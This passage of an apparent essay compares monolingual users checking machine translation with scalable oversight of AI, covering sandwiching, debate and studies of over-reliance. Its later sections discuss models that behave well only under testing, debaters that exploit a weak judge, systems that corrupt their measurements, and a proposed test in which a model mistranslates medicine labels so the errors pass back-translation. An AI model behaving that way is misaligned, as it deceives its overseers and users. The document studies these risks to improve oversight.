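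One of Cotra's three examples is translation. People fluent in both English and French first train a model to translate. Other people, who are fluent in one of the languages and know little or nothing of the other, then try to get equally good translations from it. Cotra expected them to need some combination of models that explain unfamiliar terms, work split among many people, simpler explanations from the model, and training.

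In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues turned the proposal into a procedure. The non-experts work until they are convinced that the model is reliable, and the experts then check whether they were right. If they were wrong, the researchers change the method and start again. The researchers want a method that works the first time, because in real use no expert will be there to point out a failure.

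Experiments with monolingual users and bilingual graders have much the same design as tests of how non-experts can oversee AI. In the test on Chinese discharge instructions, for example, the 65 doctors were the non-experts and the bilingual doctors were the experts.

The strict version of sandwiching excludes all data from the experts, as Cotra stressed in a reply to a reader. Back-translation and quality scores break this rule, because developers trained the software on texts that bilingual people had translated or rated. If these checks work, they show that non-experts can make good use of what bilinguals have already written. Supervising a model on work that no person has done would be harder.

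The design also needs experts who are clearly better than the model. For English to Russian or Chinese, the best systems outscored commissioned human translations in 2025, so Icelandic would now be a better target language.

### Checks and their counterparts

Most of the checks available to a monolingual user resemble a method that researchers have proposed for overseeing AI in general.

| Translation check | Oversight method | Important difference |
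|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | Testing a model's answers for consistency | The return translation can correct an error and so hide it |
| Question-answer table | Splitting a hard judgment into easier ones | Each question has an answer in the source text |
| Chatbot's assessment of a translation | AI critique, in which a model points out flaws in a model's work | The user cannot read the words that the critique is about |
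| Paired interpreters | Debate between two models | The interpreters know both languages and can correct each other |

Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study came up with their own consistency test. They asked the model about each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question and cleared the conversation between questions so that earlier replies could not influence later ones. Sending a translation to a different service for back-translation serves a similar purpose.

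In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who could not work out the answer alone decides between them. In *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem*, Christiano (2020) used translation to show where this might fail. He imagined a model trained on plenty of English and Klingon, the alien language from *Star Trek*, in a world with no bilinguals and no matched texts. In his example, one debater claims that "qapla" means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success". The evidence is many phrases that each slightly support one reading, and the judge can't interpret any of them without knowing what the other words mean.

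The problem is smaller for a language with reference books. If two chatbots disagree about "müssen nicht", the pharmacist can look it up in a German grammar written in English. But there may be no reference book that settles whether a Tigrinya phrase sounds rude.

The best recent evidence on debate comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments with 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People chose between a true and a false claim, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one claim and answered questions, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

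Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so people did only modestly better than chance even after a debate. A weighted vote among several human judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Participants in Ki and colleagues' study each judged Spanish translations alone, so groups of monolingual users may be worth testing.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens a person weighing one model's answer to a judge with a single adviser. The tenant using her translation app is in that position. But the adviser in these experiments argues for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a translation app is usually right, so the results exaggerate how badly she would do.

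Debate gave AI judges no consistent benefit. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be chance. So an office that uses one program to judge a dispute between two others should not expect the gains that human judges showed.

### Confidence and accuracy on other tasks

In the Czech and Estonian experiment, back-translation made people more confident without making their messages much better. If other kinds of AI help have the same effect, people may feel in control of systems they are not supervising well.

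Bowman and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Their participants answered difficult exam questions, and questions about a story of about 5,000 words that they had only five minutes to consult. They worked both alone and with a language model.

| Task | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the model | Confidence alone | Confidence with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 75% | 54% | 80% |
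| Questions about a story | 49% | 77% | 38% | 75% |

On both tasks people also did better than the model alone, which scored at most 67%. Their confidence ended slightly too high on the exam questions and about right on the story. This may be because participants asked the model for quotations and looked for them in the story, but had nothing to compare its claims with on the exam. The tenant is more like the exam-takers, because a quotation from the German letter would not help her. The results come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded an exceptionally good fifth person from each group.

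*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested 192 people and found less benefit. Each person answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to a model that they knew was usually but not always right. The model scored 75% by itself, so they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

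People also confirmed right answers more easily than they caught wrong ones. The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and people answered 72 of these (38%) correctly. They answered about 82% of the other questions correctly, a figure inferred from the overall score. The Spanish experiment showed a smaller gap in the same direction with most kinds of help.

Even the 38% is generous, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had changed its mind and supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people had mostly caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Reading the model's arguments for both answers beforehand helped people when the model was wrong, but did not improve their overall score. In a second experiment, participants became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones, after checking them online.

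Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the exam data from 2022. People who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly, which suggests that some of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. The gain from this strategy shrinks as models learn more. In outbound translation, the pharmacist still has the advantage of knowing what she meant to tell the patient, however good the software becomes.

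### Evidence, verdicts and missing steps

In the Spanish experiment, question-answer tables and back-translations led to less over-reliance than written explanations did. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern when people checked facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. People relied too much on an AI assistant when it showed its verdict, reasoning and confidence, but not when it showed only its search results and the passages it had selected.

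Jain and colleagues got the best results by dividing the work between a program and people. The program checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed. They accepted its rating where confidence was high and gave the remaining sentences to people. The program alone was right 87.7% of the time. Dividing the work raised this to 89.3%, and also showing people the evidence raised it to 91.3%.

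This division of labor worked because people did better than the program on sentences where its confidence was low, scoring 71% against 61%. A user who reads only one of the languages probably has no such advantage over a good program on doubtful translations, so an office would need to send those to someone who reads both.

As people got better with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more directive kinds of help began to make them perform worse. Ki and colleagues' participants judged too few sentences to show whether the same would happen with question-answer tables.

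The pharmacist's software can also omit something, and people are poor at noticing omissions in other AI output too. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted an error in most of the explanations.

| Planted error | Readers who reported an error |
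|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

When an explanation had a missing step, 39% of readers reported an error, but some of them were probably guessing, since about 15% reported an error where there was none. Confident wording made people less likely to report errors but did not change how much they trusted the system. Language models given the same task also missed omissions more often than other errors. Omissions were the most common fault in explanations that the researchers had not altered.

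A translation that loses a clause can read just as smoothly as a complete one, but software can generate questions from the source text, and a missing clause will leave one unanswered. Park and colleagues' readers had no such check, because a moral argument has no source text that lists everything it should contain.

Training may also help. In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025), four professional translators rated translations and marked errors both with and without the source, with comparable results. They had the surrounding context and knew what translation errors look like. But similar overall ratings don't show that they would have noticed the missing "auch dann" in the tenant's letter, since the English sentence made sense without it.

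### Where the comparison breaks down

For most language pairs, some people can read both languages, although Ahsan and colleagues note that bilingual raters are scarce for the less common pairs. In Christiano's Klingon example there are no such people, and animal communication may be a real case of the same problem. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation for Understanding Animal Communication* develops a mathematical framework for translating from a species such as whales into English without any matched texts, and nobody could grade the result by reading both the original and the translation.

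Christiano suggested training a helper model to explain Klingon phrases. A person would use the explanations to predict the next word of a Klingon text, and developers would reward the helper when the prediction was right. The same helper could then explain a Klingon sentence to someone judging its translation. He called this a "vague hope". One reader of his post pointed out that if the next word in a list of fruit was the Klingon for "pineapple", the helper could hint at a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. The person would then predict the word correctly without learning anything about the rest of the text.

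Translation errors are also mostly not strategic. The tenant's app did not drop "auch dann" to get past a check. A system trying to deceive the tenant could translate its own false English back into German that resembled the original letter. In her post, Cotra was very uncertain how far work on current models would help with AI that behaves well only while people are testing it, though she expected milder forms of this behavior to appear first.

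Training can teach a model to exploit a checker even when nobody intends it. Carro and colleagues cite research in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A translation company could cause something similar by training its app on ratings from monolingual users, because those ratings would mostly reward smooth text.

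People often see the consequences of a translation, though usually late. The tenant's payments stop, for instance, but the office can restore them once she explains. Christiano worried about systems whose decisions people can judge only by their results. Such systems tend to optimize for whatever people can measure, which may not be what people want, and to corrupt the measurements. Some of the systems' mistakes may also be irreversible.

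The source text limits what counts as a correct translation. Two bilingual readers may disagree about tone, but they will usually agree that "must not stop" has become "need not stop". Christiano contrasts translation with a model's intuition that a business plan will make a lot of money, which nobody can check against a text. Software is an intermediate case. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to people who describe the program they want in ordinary language and cannot review the code. They know roughly what they want but cannot specify it fully, so even an expert has no complete description to compare the program with.

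### Is it useful practice?

Cotra argues for sandwiching mainly on the grounds that people should practise supervising models that know more than they do before such models can do catastrophic harm. Christiano thought translation was a good problem to study because models will increasingly base their answers on patterns in data that no person has learned.

Some readers of Cotra's post were sceptical. One compared the problem to a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what he wants but not the law, and even after centuries of practice, an owner who also knows the law would usually get a much better contract. Governments deal with translations they can't read by employing another expert, which supports this reader's doubt. Another reader feared that the problem would be too easy, because developers could train models on experts' work. Machine translation improved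 largely in that way, so its success is little evidence about fields where no expert work exists.

The objection about deception is easier to address with an experiment. In the translation experiments so far, the errors came from ordinary software or from researchers' own edits. Bowman and colleagues think debate suits sandwiching partly because it gives even a normally helpful model a reason to mislead the judge. Researchers could likewise instruct a model to mistranslate medicine labels in ways that survive back-translation, and see which checks still protect a monolingual user. Bilingual graders could score the results in an afternoon, but most of the work that safety researchers worry about could not be graded that quickly.
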